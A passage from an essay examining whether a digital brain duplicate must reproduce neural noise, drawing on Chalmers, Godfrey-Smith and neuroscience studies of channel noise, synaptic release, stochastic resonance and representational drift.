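Godfrey-Smith summarizes Chalmers' argument in terms of the noise band, so that a duplicate only has to give a result within the original's range of possible outcomes. Chalmers' phrase "might have produced" suggests this reading. But Chalmers clearly doesn't have a permanently silent synapse in mind, because his copy follows the brain's own rules to very high precision. His conclusion that the copy has the same capacities also requires something close to the same-probabilities standard. Someone who usually catches a ball has a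 different capacity from someone who catches one in a thousand, although either might catch or drop the next one.

Chalmers' account of functional organization supports the same conclusion. His basic rule is that a state and an input must "reliably" cause the right next state, but if a synapse releases transmitter on only 30% of spikes, a spike doesn't reliably cause either release or silence. Such a synapse needs the probabilistic version of his format, where the obvious requirement is that each combination of state and input gives every possible next state the right probability.

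This requirement must cover the parts jointly as well as individually. If two synapses each release on 30% of spikes independently, they both release on 9% of the spikes that reach them together. If a single fluctuation controls them both, they may both release on 30%. In that case, a copy that generated noise separately for each synapse would match each one's release rate but not how often they release together.

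### Why more precision does not secure the same output

More precise calculation can keep a copy within the same-output standard only for a limited time if its errors double at every step. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches order 1, as large as the quantity itself, after about 33 steps, and an error of 10⁻²⁰ does so after about 66. Doubling the number of decimal places therefore only doubles the time before the copy diverges from the original. If each step took a millisecond, following the original for a day would require about 26 million decimal places for every quantity. Even that precision would not be enough if the original were noisy, because the copy would also have to receive the same random disturbances at the same moments.

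In a stable system, errors shrink, so a copy with modest precision can follow the original closely. But in a general argument about brains, we can't assume that every relevant process is stable.

In *Reality+*, Chalmers nevertheless wrote that a perfect simulation of his brain and body "will behave exactly like me" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2025, *Simulation Scenarios*). If he meant this literally, he was claiming that the simulation would produce the same outputs as the original, which the argument from noise doesn't support. Chalmers has replied to earlier criticism of perfect simulation by saying that the hypothesis that we live in a simulation requires only humanlike simulations, not perfect copies of actual people. Godfrey-Smith answers that he was instead criticizing the use of perfect simulation as a premise in arguments that a mind's material doesn't matter.

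Chalmers could restate that premise in terms of probabilities. It would then require only that gradually replacing a person's neurons with chips doesn't make the person more likely to report that their experience has changed. What they say could still differ from what they would have said with neurons.

### Rounding errors that favour some outcomes

In the main text of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers treats copying the noise as optional, writing that we can approximate the noise process "if we want to". But in a note he says that doing so is probably a good idea, in case a particular pattern of rounding at the 10⁻¹⁰ level biases the distribution of behaviour. He suggests approximating both the system's state and the distribution of its noise to the 10⁻²⁰ level.

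The precaution matters because averaging reduces random errors but not a shared bias. Suppose again that 10,000 neurons each signal a quantity with a random error of 10%, and that the copy's neurons also all round down by 0.1%. In a single neuron, the rounding error is a hundredth the size of the noise and would be very hard to detect. In the average of all 10,000, the random error falls to about 0.1%, the same size as the rounding error.

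Rounding can also distort a system's behaviour much more severely. The doubling map is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and discards any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. In exact arithmetic, almost every starting number produces a sequence that covers the whole range evenly. But in binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and a computer stores only finitely many digits, so eventually only zeros remain. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, followed every available starting number at 24 levels of precision and found that all of them had reached zero after 149 steps.

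They found a less extreme version of the problem in the logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x). At single precision, a common standard for computer arithmetic, there are just over a billion possible starting numbers, but after 100 steps the computer could reach fewer than a million. As the number of reachable states shrinks, averages over a run can drift from the correct values, so a longer run may give a worse answer.

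Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a computed path stays close to an exact path of the system, one the original might have followed. Ah-Weng and Coveney point out that such results don't in general guarantee the right long-run averages. The doubling map shows why. The computer makes no rounding error, and each computed path to zero is one the exact map also follows from the same starting number. But these paths are extremely untypical of the exact map, so a copy can meet the noise-band standard at every step and still have the wrong statistics.

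Adding noise would fix this fault. If the program put a random 0 or 1 in the last binary place at each step, the number would never run out of digits and would visit the available values evenly. Ah-Weng and Coveney also tested stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random but favours the nearer value. It makes no difference to the doubling map, where there is nothing to round. Across their other tests, it kept some averages accurate for much longer but left others severely biased. An engineer therefore can't assume that any convenient source of randomness can replace the brain's own noise.

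None of these maps models a brain, so the results show that rounding bias is possible but don't show that it would be serious in a brain simulation. Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist, is more optimistic and argues that a discrete description combined with noise can characterize chaotic neural processes well, up to a limit that depends on the size of the discrete steps.

### Pseudo-random numbers and physical randomness

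A digital copy that reproduces the brain's noise needs a source of variation. It could use a physical source, such as electrical noise in a circuit, or a pseudo-random generator, a program that calculates an irregular sequence from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so one might object that the program has no real probabilities, because the seed determines whether the copied synapse will respond to each spike.

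Turing observed that we can't normally tell by watching a machine whether it contains a random element, because a machine that made its choices from the digits of π would look much the same. For example, a copied synapse could use one digit for each spike and release when the digit is 0, 1 or 2. The first ten digits after the decimal point are 1415926535, so it would release on the first, third and sixth spikes. The next ten are 8979323846, so it would release only once. Unlike the copy with a fixed cycle, this one has no pattern that an observer would easily notice. But two synapses using the same digits would always release together, so each would need its own part of the sequence.

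Whether such a copy has the right probabilities depends on the level of detail. Variation counts as noise if the input and the recorded state don't determine it, even if a fuller description would. Part of a neuron's variability comes from jostling molecules, so a description that included every molecule might leave much less to chance, just as a description of the copy that included the generator's seed would leave nothing to chance. If we leave the molecules out of the comparison, we can reasonably leave out the generator's internal state too. If we include both, the copy is organized differently from the neuron at that level, and replacing the generator with a physical source of randomness wouldn't remove the difference.

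Pseudo-random numbers can therefore meet the same-probabilities standard at a level of detail that omits their source, if the generator is good enough. Its sequence must have the right frequencies and no pattern that could affect the rest of the system. Wherever the brain's noise is independent of the input or of other parts, the sequence must be too. It also must not start repeating during the copy's lifetime, though any deterministic program with finite memory will repeat itself if it runs long enough without new input.

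*Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) makes this last point about chaotic maps on a computer, and reports that the longest cycle grows only as the square root of the number of available values. By that rule, a poorly designed generator with 2³² (about four billion) possible values might repeat after roughly 65,000 steps. Good design avoids the problem. For example, a generator that passed through all 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-digit binary number would take about ten trillion years to repeat, even at 10¹⁸ numbers a second.

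The probabilities would still match only approximately. A generator that produces 32-digit binary fractions can't give a probability of exactly 0.3, but it can come within about 10⁻¹⁰. This amounts to at most about one extra or missing release in nine billion spikes.

Some philosophers might insist that real chance is part of the brain's organization, perhaps because quantum events affect when a neuron fires. A purely deterministic program would then fail, but an engineer could connect the copy to a physical source of randomness. Turing already described digital computers with a random element, such as an electronic equivalent of throwing a die. Braverman and colleagues also let the computer receive random bits where necessary when they state the thesis that a computer can simulate any physical system over a fixed period. Requiring physical randomness would therefore rule out some programs,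 but it wouldn't rule out silicon. Whatever the source of the random numbers, the engineer would still have to turn them into the brain's own pattern of variation, which requires measuring how neurons vary.

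## Finding out how noisy neurons are and whether the noise does work

When an experimenter plays the same sound to an animal twice, a neuron may fire five spikes the first time and nine the second. Part of the difference may come from molecules moving at random inside the cell, and part from other influences, such as whether the animal was paying attention. Both count as noise unless someone records them. An engineer could imitate the effect of the molecules with a random-number generator, but would need a model of attention to imitate the effect of attention. What a copy needs therefore depends on where the brain's variation comes from, how large it is and whether it contributes to how the brain works.

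### Heat, ion channels and synapses

Heat is the basic source of physical randomness in neurons. Godfrey-Smith uses the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann's phrase "molecular storm" to describe conditions inside a cell. At the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), water molecules hit every larger molecule trillions of times a second. The parts of a cell that build proteins and do its other work are subject to much stronger forces than they can exert. Cells get consistent results by biasing these random movements in useful directions.

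Random molecular movements don't necessarily make a whole neuron unpredictable, because they can average out. In the case of ion channels, how well they do so depends on the number of channels. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains that a channel switches between open and closed shapes in less than a microsecond. Heat makes the moment of switching random, although the voltage across the membrane affects how likely a switch is. If N channels are each open with probability p, independently of one another, the number open has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). With 10,000 channels and p = 0.5, about 5,000 are open at any moment, give or take 50 (1%). With 100 channels, about 50 are open, give or take 5 (10%).

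Thinner axons are therefore much noisier. The squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre across, behaves almost deterministically. Most local connections in the mammalian cortex run through axons about 0.3 micrometres across, some 3,000 times thinner. In axons thinner than that, a single sodium channel opening by chance can trigger a spike without any input. Below about 0.1 micrometres, these stray spikes would be so frequent that the axon would be useless for signalling, and the thinnest axons known in any species are about that size.

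Even a large number of channels doesn't guarantee precise timing. A spike begins when a fairly small number of channels open near the threshold voltage and the current they admit opens many more. Simulations suggest that the precision of its timing depends on that small number, not on the much larger number open at its peak. One simulation modelled a million individual channels in an axon 0.2 micrometres thick and repeated the same input 60 times. Although the channels were the only source of variation, the timing of the spikes came to vary by milliseconds as they travelled along the axon. Channel noise stopped fewer than 3% of spikes, even in very thin axons.

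Synapses add more variation. A small synapse in the brain typically responds to a spike by releasing either one packet of about 2,000 transmitter molecules or none. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Schug, Benzing and Steger, 2021) cites measurements in which connections with as many as ten release sites failed completely on about 30% to 40% of spikes. If the ten sites were independent and equally reliable, each would have released a packet on only about 10% of spikes, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. The size of the response to a packet also varies, usually by more than 20% of its average, depending on factors such as how full the packet was, where in the synapse it opened and how many receptors responded. At many synapses, molecular randomness is large enough to explain all of this variation.

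*A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks synaptic noise as the largest source of unpredictable variation in a neuron, with channel noise second. But "synaptic noise" here means the irregular arrival of spikes from other cells. Those spikes are inputs, so a researcher who recorded all of them would no longer count them as noise.

Researchers often measure a neuron's variability with the Fano factor, which is the variance of its spike count across repeated trials divided by the average count. The Fano factor is 0 for a neuron that always fires the same number of spikes, and 1 for a neuron whose spikes occur completely at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). A Poisson neuron that averages nine spikes has a standard deviation of three. The Fano factors of cortical neurons range from near 0 to above 1, and the same neuron can have different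 values for different stimuli. An engineer building a copy of a brain therefore can't use a single figure for its noise.

### Precise and imprecise spikes from the same neuron

In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski removed most of the unrecorded influences on a neuron by studying slices of rat neocortex in a dish and injecting current into the cells. *Transient Resetting* describes the design. When the current was constant, a neuron produced a different train of spikes on each repetition. The experimenters then added random fluctuations to the current and replayed the same fluctuating current every time. The neuron produced almost the same spikes on each repetition, at times that matched to within a millisecond. Because the added fluctuations were identical on every trial, they were part of the input, although people often call them noise.

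The likely explanation is how fast the voltage is rising when it reaches the threshold. Suppose random channel openings shift the voltage by 0.2 millivolts. If a constant current is raising the voltage by only 0.05 millivolts per millisecond near the threshold, the shift moves the spike by four milliseconds. If a sharp fluctuation is raising it by 2 millivolts per millisecond, the spike moves by a tenth of a millisecond. Timing errors also accumulate under a constant current, because each spike's timing affects the next, while a sharp fluctuation realigns the spikes across repetitions. *Accurate and Fast Simulation of Channel Noise in Conductance-Based Model Neurons* adds that large fluctuations briefly push the voltage down, which reduces the channel noise itself.

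Later experiments found limits to this precision. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* reports that cortical neurons became more reliable as fluctuations in the current grew, but that at certain strengths a small change in the current greatly changed the spike times. More recently, *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* found that inhibitory cells containing the protein parvalbumin fired more reliably than the other types of neuron tested. The voltage below the firing threshold was generally highly repeatable, but it hardly predicted how reliable a neuron's spikes were (correlation 0.11). A copy that gave every neuron the same amount of noise would therefore be wrong even within a small piece of cortex.

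Mainen and Sejnowski showed that a neuron can turn current into spikes very precisely, but they injected the current into the cell body, bypassing the synapses, where transmitter release is random. Their result therefore doesn't show that neurons in a living brain fire this precisely. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* gives this randomness as a reason to doubt that the cortex's variability is essentially deterministic.

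### One extra spike in a living cortex

Small random events matter more if a network amplifies them. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, tested this in anaesthetised rats. They injected tiny pulses of current, shaped like the effect of a single synaptic input, into 40 neurons in the area of cortex that responds to the whiskers. Each picocoulomb of charge raised the chance of a spike in the next five milliseconds by about 0.061. They estimated from earlier recordings that a typical excitatory input delivers 0.31 picocoulombs, so one input adds about 0.019 to the chance of a spike. A neuron in this area connects to about 1,500 others, so one extra spike should cause about 28 more in those cells (1,500 × 0.019).

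The team calculated this figure rather than counting spikes, and it is uncertain by about 13 in either direction. If the growth continued unchecked, five rounds would produce about 17 million extra spikes. But some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory neurons and prevent other spikes, so missing spikes soon become as common as extra ones.

In a second experiment, London and colleagues triggered single spikes in one neuron at a time, 13,000 times across ten neurons, and recorded from its neighbours with a 16-channel probe. They had calculated that the neighbours' firing rate would briefly rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. The measured rise was 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds. The agreement makes the figure of 28 more credible, although the experiment measured the average effect on the neighbourhood and could not follow the chain of spikes.

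London and colleagues estimated that the amplified disturbances make a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and they described this variation as pure noise. A neuron could fire at a precise moment despite this noise only if its voltage rose very steeply. In their recordings, a rise steep enough for one-millisecond precision happened about once every three hours per neuron. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the average firing of many neurons, rather than the exact time of each spike, carries information. They accepted that steep rises might be more common in awake animals and that their analysis assumed that a neuron's inputs simply add up. They also limited the conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and later stages of processing.

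Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the whisker area in awake mice that had learned to touch objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the spike counts often varied as little as was mathematically possible. That minimum is above zero when the average isn't a whole number, because a neuron can't fire a fraction of a spike. If a neuron averages 0.3 spikes per touch, the least variable pattern is one spike on 30% of touches and none on the rest, which has a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.3 for a Poisson process. The two studies differ in species, layer of cortex, wakefulness and stimulus, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that even one area of cortex can be precise in some conditions and very noisy in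 others, and the noise in a copy would have to change with conditions in the same way.

If the amplification that London and colleagues measured is typical, no copy of a brain could meet the same-output standard for long. If one synapse released transmitter in the copy but not in the original, spikes throughout the surrounding network would soon differ. The network need not add any randomness itself, since a deterministic network could amplify disturbances just as strongly. In the brain, this amplification lets random molecular events change which neurons fire.

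### Noise that the brain tolerates

Even a large amount of noise might not affect anything the brain does with its spikes. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network that infers the causes of its inputs. Injecting a very small amount of noise shifted the spike times noticeably but barely changed the accuracy of the answer. With noise 30 times stronger, the pattern of spikes was completely different, but the errors grew only modestly. The answer depended on slower changes in firing across the whole population, so many different patterns of spikes could represent it.

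A copy doesn't need to reproduce noise of this kind. Chalmers' argument that a close approximation is good enough fits this case best, since he treats noise as a limit on useful precision. But the copy needs whatever makes the noise harmless. Replacing a thousand noisy neurons with one very precise component might preserve the answer, but the result would not be a functional duplicate at the level of neurons.

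Noise that makes the brain worse at something is a harder case. Later processing cannot recover a signal weaker than the noise in the sense organs, so a copy with less noisy sense organs might hear sounds that the original misses. That copy could be acceptable if a duplicate only needs all the original's abilities, but not if it must give each response with the same probability.

Less noisy parts might also be poorly matched to the rest of the system, because the brain has adjusted to its own noise. When people judge an object's size by sight and touch, they weight each sense in inverse proportion to the variance of its errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres for touch and 1 millimetre for sight. The best weights are then 0.2 for touch and 0.8 for sight, and the combined error is about 0.9 millimetres. A copy with perfect touch and the old weights would still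 rely mostly on sight, so its error would fall only to 0.8 millimetres. If it could adjust its weights to rely on touch alone, the error would disappear, but it would then combine its senses differently from the original.

### Noise that helps the brain detect weak signals

Noise can also be useful. The best-known mechanism is stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise helps a system with a threshold to detect a weak signal. For example, a neuron that fires only when its input exceeds 10 units never fires in response to a signal that alternates between 4 and 8, so it transmits nothing about the signal. If the input also includes noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the neuron still almost never fires. With a standard deviation of 2, it fires at about 16% of the moments when the signal is high and 0.1% of those when it is low, so a spike is strong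 evidence of a high signal. With a standard deviation of 20, the figures are 46% and 38%, so a spike is only weak evidence.

McDonnell and Ward (2011) describe experiments that found this pattern in animals and people. In one, researchers directed air currents at the receptors crickets use to detect predators and recorded from the neurons connected to them. Those neurons carried the most information when the researchers added an intermediate amount of noise to the air current. In a human study, volunteers listened to barely audible tones while noise played in their left ear. An intermediate level of noise strengthened the brain's synchronized response to the tones, both within and between brain regions.

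These experiments show that brains can benefit from noise added from outside, but not that they use the noise they already have. McDonnell and Ward, who make this criticism themselves, argue that an experimenter who wants to show that a brain uses its own noise should specify what a neural system is supposed to do, reduce its natural noise and check whether it does the job less well. This is difficult but possible. They cite an experiment on retinal cells in which removing the correlations between noisy inputs, while leaving the noise itself, made the cells' signals less precise.

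Where the brain does use noise like this, a copy has to match how often variations of each size occur and, as the retinal result suggests, which cells vary together. Too little noise would be as bad as too much. An engineer might get the same sensitivity without noise by lowering the threshold. In the example above, a noiseless neuron with a threshold of 6 would detect the signal perfectly. But it would be better than the original at this task and respond differently to other inputs, so it would be a redesign rather than a duplicate.

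### Random release, energy and learning

Synapses sometimes fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. Schug and colleagues investigated whether these failures might save energy in a whole network, even though each one seems to waste a spike. They trained artificial neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each synapse had a strength m and a release probability p, and they used its average effect, pm, as a measure of the energy it consumed. During training, the release probability rose at synapses that needed large corrections and fell at the others. These networks obtained more information about the digits per unit of energy than networks whose synapses always released.

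The energy saving came from making a few important synapses reliable and leaving the rest unreliable, not from randomness alone. Schug and colleagues also built networks in which every synapse had the same fixed release probability, equal to the average in the networks that had learned theirs, and these used more energy than the networks with no randomness. When the researchers removed synapses from a network with learned probabilities, it continued to recognise digits much better if they removed those with the lowest probabilities first than if they removed them in a random order. But the networks without randomness had no comparable way of concentrating energy on important synapses, so the experiment doesn't show that a deterministic network with such a method would do worse.

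Schug and colleagues also found that networks with learned release probabilities remembered earlier tasks better than ordinary networks did. They trained the networks on five tasks in succession, each of which involved telling odd from even in a new pair of digits. Synapses with high release probabilities changed more slowly, which protected what they had already learned. When the researchers fixed every release probability at 0.5 but let each synapse learn at the speed its own probability would have set, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on these tasks and by 5.6 points on a different series.

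These results come from a model that uses average synaptic strength as only a rough substitute for the energy a real brain uses. Evidence from animals supports the general idea that precision takes a lot of energy. A fly's light receptors account for about 10% of the energy it uses at rest, and *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* links the precision of cortical signals to the food supply. If real synapses work as the model does, a copy has to match each synapse's release probability and the way learning changes it. A copy that gave every synapse the average probability would have the right total amount of noise but lose the benefit.

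### Variability as a way of representing uncertainty

Another proposal is that the brain represents uncertainty by varying its activity. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* mentions this idea, known as probabilistic sampling, among the possible functions of neural variability. Suppose an animal seen through fog is a dog with probability 0.7 and a fox with probability 0.3. A sampling network would show its "dog" activity pattern about 70% of the time and its "fox" pattern the rest of the time. Other parts of the brain could then estimate the probabilities from how often each pattern appeared.

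Sampling takes time because a few samples give only a rough estimate. In this example, the estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n) after n independent samples, which is about 0.14 after ten samples and 0.05 after a hundred. A brain that had to act quickly would need to rely on a rough estimate or take many samples in parallel.

The theory predicts that activity varies less when the evidence is clearer. Finding this would support the theory only weakly, because a strong input can also make neurons more regular by overriding their noise, as the fluctuating current did in Mainen and Sejnowski's slices. A more convincing test would change the uncertainty without changing the strength of the input, and check whether the frequency of each pattern of activity followed the probabilities.

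If the theory is right, the noise carries information about the world, and removing it would leave the network fixed on "dog", with nothing in its activity to represent uncertainty. A copy would need to reproduce the full distribution of activity, including how it changes with the evidence and which neurons vary together. Good pseudo-random numbers would be enough for this. A copy that instead stored the probability as the number 0.7 would have the same information but would be organized differently at the level of neurons.

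### Variation that comes from an unrecorded state

Some of what looks like noise may be a signal or a state that the experimenter hasn't measured. Suppose a neuron fires 12 spikes when an animal is attentive and 8 when it isn't, and the animal is attentive half of the time. A researcher who doesn't record attention will measure an average of 10 spikes with a variance of 4. A copy has to include attention to behave correctly. If it chose between 8 and 12 at random, it would match the average and variance, but it would often respond strongly when the rest of the system was inattentive. Two such neurons choosing independently would also disagree half of the time, while the originals always agree.

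Real variation is probably a mixture of randomness and the effects of unrecorded states such as attention. If the neuron's count also varied randomly within each state, with a variance of 10, the total variance would be 14, and attention would explain 4 of that, or about 29%. A researcher who recorded attention could remove only that part. *Neural Code* describes a continuing debate over how much of the brain's variability comes from unrecorded influences. Neurons recorded together often vary together, which is a reason to suspect such influences, because independent molecular events in separate cells wouldn't produce that pattern. But the correlation doesn't settle the question, because a network can spread one cell's random disturbance to many others.

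Statistical tests on the spikes of a single neuron can't settle it either. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* presents a model whose output neurons follow deterministic rules but whose spike trains closely resemble Poisson processes, with Fano factors of about 1.4. The spike trains looked equally random when the network sustained its own activity without outside noise. Information theory gives a more general reason for caution, because an efficient code removes every predictable pattern from a message, which makes the signal look random to anyone who doesn't know the code.

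Recording several neurons together can reveal order that doesn't show in any one of them. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* reports patterns of spikes in the living cortex that stretch or shrink in time from one trial to the next. For example, three neurons might fire 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds after a touch on one trial and after 12, 24 and 36 milliseconds on another. Each neuron seems imprecise on its own, but stretching the whole pattern by 20% accounts for all three differences. Apparent noise may also come from a neuron's own past. Godfrey-Smith argues that a neuron's changing response to a repeated stimulus is not mere noise, because it reflects the cell's recent history and gives the brain something useful learning can build on.

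Experiments can help separate these possibilities. If recording more of the system makes the variation predictable, the variation came from a hidden state. If it remains unpredictable, the experimenter can try reducing it to see whether the brain performs worse. Neither test is conclusive, because part of the system always goes unrecorded and the noise may help with an untested task. McDonnell and Ward also note that a signal for one computation can be noise for another.

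An engineer who doesn't know what a source of variation does could copy the process that generates it, down to individual ion channels. This would take an enormous amount of computation for a whole brain, so modellers often replace the separate channels with a formula for their combined noise. *Accurate and Fast Simulation of Channel Noise in Conductance-Based Model Neurons* tested such a formula in a single-compartment model, which gives the whole cell one voltage. The formula agreed very well with a simulation of the separate channels on the reliability of spikes. In thin axons, however, groups of channels can retain traces of earlier spikes for several hundred milliseconds, so the noise affects some sequences of spikes less than others. Formulas of this kind can miss that effect, and a copy that missed it would have the right amount of noise but the wrong dependence on the neuron's recent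 spikes.

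## Checking whether the rules stay fixed

An engineer who had measured everything about a neuron, including its noise, could in principle build a copy that matched it on the day of the measurements. The copy would keep matching only if the neuron's update rule, its rule for getting from one state to the next, stayed the same. An update rule can include probabilities, so noise alone doesn't mean the rule has changed.

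Godfrey-Smith thinks neurons' rules change. In his reply to Chalmers, he describes them as "always changing as a result of the activity of the system itself", and also because the system is embedded in other biological processes. Evidence that activity changes neurons can therefore support his view, and so can evidence that they change while inactive.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith treats this sensitivity to history as raw material for learning. He contrasts living systems with computers, which engineers design to change as little as possible through use "except when this changeability is programmed in". This exception allows for a copy whose program includes the brain's changes, but the engineer would have to know what changes in a brain and why.

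### One neuron and 1.7 million identical pulses

Godfrey-Smith cites an experiment in which Gal and colleagues observed single neurons for much longer than usual (*Dynamics of excitability over extended timescales in cultured cortical neurons*, 2010). They grew cortical neurons from newborn rats on arrays of electrodes and blocked the synapses with drugs, which isolated each neuron from its neighbours. They gave a neuron a long series of identical electrical pulses. When the pulses came once a second, every pulse triggered a spike.

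*Self-organized criticality in single neuron excitability* (Gal and Marom, 2012) describes how more frequent pulses changed the behaviour of neurons. The delay between pulse and spike grew, then settled at a new value. Above a critical rate, which varied considerably between neurons, some pulses failed to trigger a spike and the delays became irregular. One neuron received 20 pulses a second for 24 hours, or about 1.7 million pulses.

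That neuron's unbroken runs of spikes had a typical length, as they would if it had a constant chance of failing to respond to each pulse. But the lengths of its silences roughly followed a power law, so very long silences were far more common than they would be if it had a constant chance of recovering. For example, if the chance of recovery were always 50%, only about one silence in a million would last for more than 20 pulses. If the share of silences longer than n pulses fell in proportion to 1/n, about one in 20 could last that long. Gal and colleagues also found that neurons moved between several fairly stable patterns of response, and that a neuron's initial pattern was a poor guide to its later behaviour. An engineer who tested a neuron for only a few hundred milliseconds could therefore copy the wrong pattern.

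Each step in such a change can be tiny. *Computational paradigm for dynamic logic-gates in neuronal activity* (2014) describes an experiment in which an isolated neuron received ten pulses a second, and its response delay grew by a few microseconds with each spike. After about 650 pulses, the neuron began to respond irregularly. If each spike added four microseconds, 650 spikes would add 2.6 milliseconds, a large increase in a delay that is typically several milliseconds long.

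Later experiments found similar effects with other methods. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Cell Excitability by Optogenetics in Ex Vivo Neuronal Cultures* (2022), Gjorgievska and Giugliano triggered spikes with light and concluded that past stimuli significantly affected a neuron's activity. In *Synaptic dynamics contribute to long-term single neuron response fluctuations* (2014), Reinartz, Biro and colleagues stimulated neurons through their synapses and found that changes in the synapses added to the variation in their responses. In a working brain, then, a neuron's response depends on the history of its inputs as well as its own history.

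All of these neurons grew in dishes, and the rat neurons received far more regular stimulation than a brain provides. Cao notes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that cultured neurons also have unusual combinations of receptors. So the figures may not hold for living animals, although it would be surprising if neurons in a brain were unaffected by their own history. Gal and Marom report that the changes caused by faster pulses were fully reversible. A neuron that returns to its old behaviour when the pulses slow down may have followed the same rule throughout and only changed state.

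### Synapses that change without relevant activity

Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, investigated how much of the change in synapses comes from their activity. They tracked individual synapses between cultured rat neurons for days and estimated each one's size from the brightness of a fluorescent protein. Over two days, the difference between a synapse's largest and smallest size was on average 37% of its mean size. Electrical stimulation used to strengthen synapses produces changes about as large. When Dvorkin and Ziv suppressed the network's spikes with a drug, the figure was still 23% to 24%. But suppressing spikes also makes synapses grow in compensation, so this figure doesn't measure spontaneous change alone.

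The researchers got better evidence from pairs of synapses that connected the same axon to the same neuron. Both synapses receive the same spikes, so they should grow and shrink together if activity controls their size. To ensure that the synapses used for comparison had different histories, the researchers divided each culture in two with a barrier that let only a few axons through. Across 271 pairs from 29 neurons, the sizes of synapses with a shared axon had an average correlation over time of 0.28, compared with 0.11 for synapses with different axons. Measurement error could explain only part of the low correlation, because the researchers still measured a correlation of 0.78 when they varied the brightness of their laser to make all the synapses seem to change together.

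Dvorkin and Ziv estimated that about 40% of the change came from the history of activity at particular synapses, 10% from processes affecting the whole cell and 50% from spontaneous processes within each synapse. A rough calculation gives a similar division. If the changes in each synapse of a pair have a shared part and an independent part, the correlation between the two synapses equals the shared part's fraction of the variance. Among pairs on the same dendrite, the average rank correlation across experiments was 0.36 with a shared axon and 0.06 without one. The highest correlation the method could detect was about 0.76, and dividing by this to correct for the limit gives 47% and 8%. The difference of 39 percentage points is the effect of sharing an axon, and the remaining 53% is independent.

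Some of the independent part may still depend on history. The same spikes reach both synapses, but each synapse releases transmitter on only some of them, so the two can have different histories of release. The result doesn't seem to be limited to cultures. Dvorkin and Ziv also examined published measurements of 124 pairs of synapses from a mouse's cortex, each pair sharing an axon and a dendrite, and found a correlation of 0.23 between the sizes of the two synapses, the same as in their own cultures.

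If so much of the change is spontaneous, a copy whose synapses changed only in response to activity would be too stable. In a better copy, synapses would also change size at random, with the right frequencies and magnitudes. They would gradually diverge from the original's, but the copy could still meet the same-probabilities standard, which can apply to slow changes in a synapse as well as to its response to a single spike.

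### Neurons that change what they respond to

Over longer periods, neurons can change which stimuli or events they respond to, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017), Laura Driscoll and colleagues followed the same neurons for weeks in mice that had learned to run through a virtual maze. Different neurons were active at different stages of the run. These patterns were mostly stable within a day, but over several weeks many neurons became active at a different stage or stopped taking part. The mice still performed the task well.

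In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Carl Schoonover and colleagues found drift in an area of the mouse brain that processes smells. A computer program could identify an odour from the neurons' responses on any given day, but a program trained on the first day's responses did little better than chance after 32 days. Smelling the same odour every day slowed the drift, and it sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

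More recent studies have tried to find the causes. Nitzan Geva and colleagues (2023) recorded from the hippocampus, where many neurons fire when an animal is in a particular place, while mice explored two familiar environments at different intervals. They report in *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift* that time changed how active the neurons were, while experience changed which places they responded to. Small differences in what the animals sensed or did could also have produced some of the apparent drift in earlier studies. Jason Climer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* using virtual reality to control what mice saw and smelled. The drift continued, and the most excitable neurons drifted least.

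An engineer therefore couldn't reproduce drift just by changing each neuron at random at the average rate. The copy's responses to a familiar odour would drift as quickly as its responses to a rare one, and its excitable neurons would be no more stable than the others. The rest of the copy would also have to keep working despite the drift. If the neurons that receive signals about an odour always processed them in the same way, an animal would presumably stop recognising the odour after a month. Those neurons must either adjust or rely on some feature of the activity that stays the same.

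Drift supports Godfrey-Smith's claim most clearly when we describe the brain neuron by neuron. In a coarser description, the rule linking an odour to the animal's behaviour may not change. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the stable patterns in living things to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while everything in it moves. Chirimuuta concludes that biologists need descriptions at an intermediate level, because these patterns are hard to see in individual cells. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be useful but leaves open whether different materials could satisfy any of them.

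### A fixed rule over a larger state

A defender of duplicates can accept these findings and still deny that the underlying rule changes. A rule that changes at one level of detail may be a fixed rule over a larger state at a finer level. In the earlier example, grouping two states together made constant probabilities appear to change.

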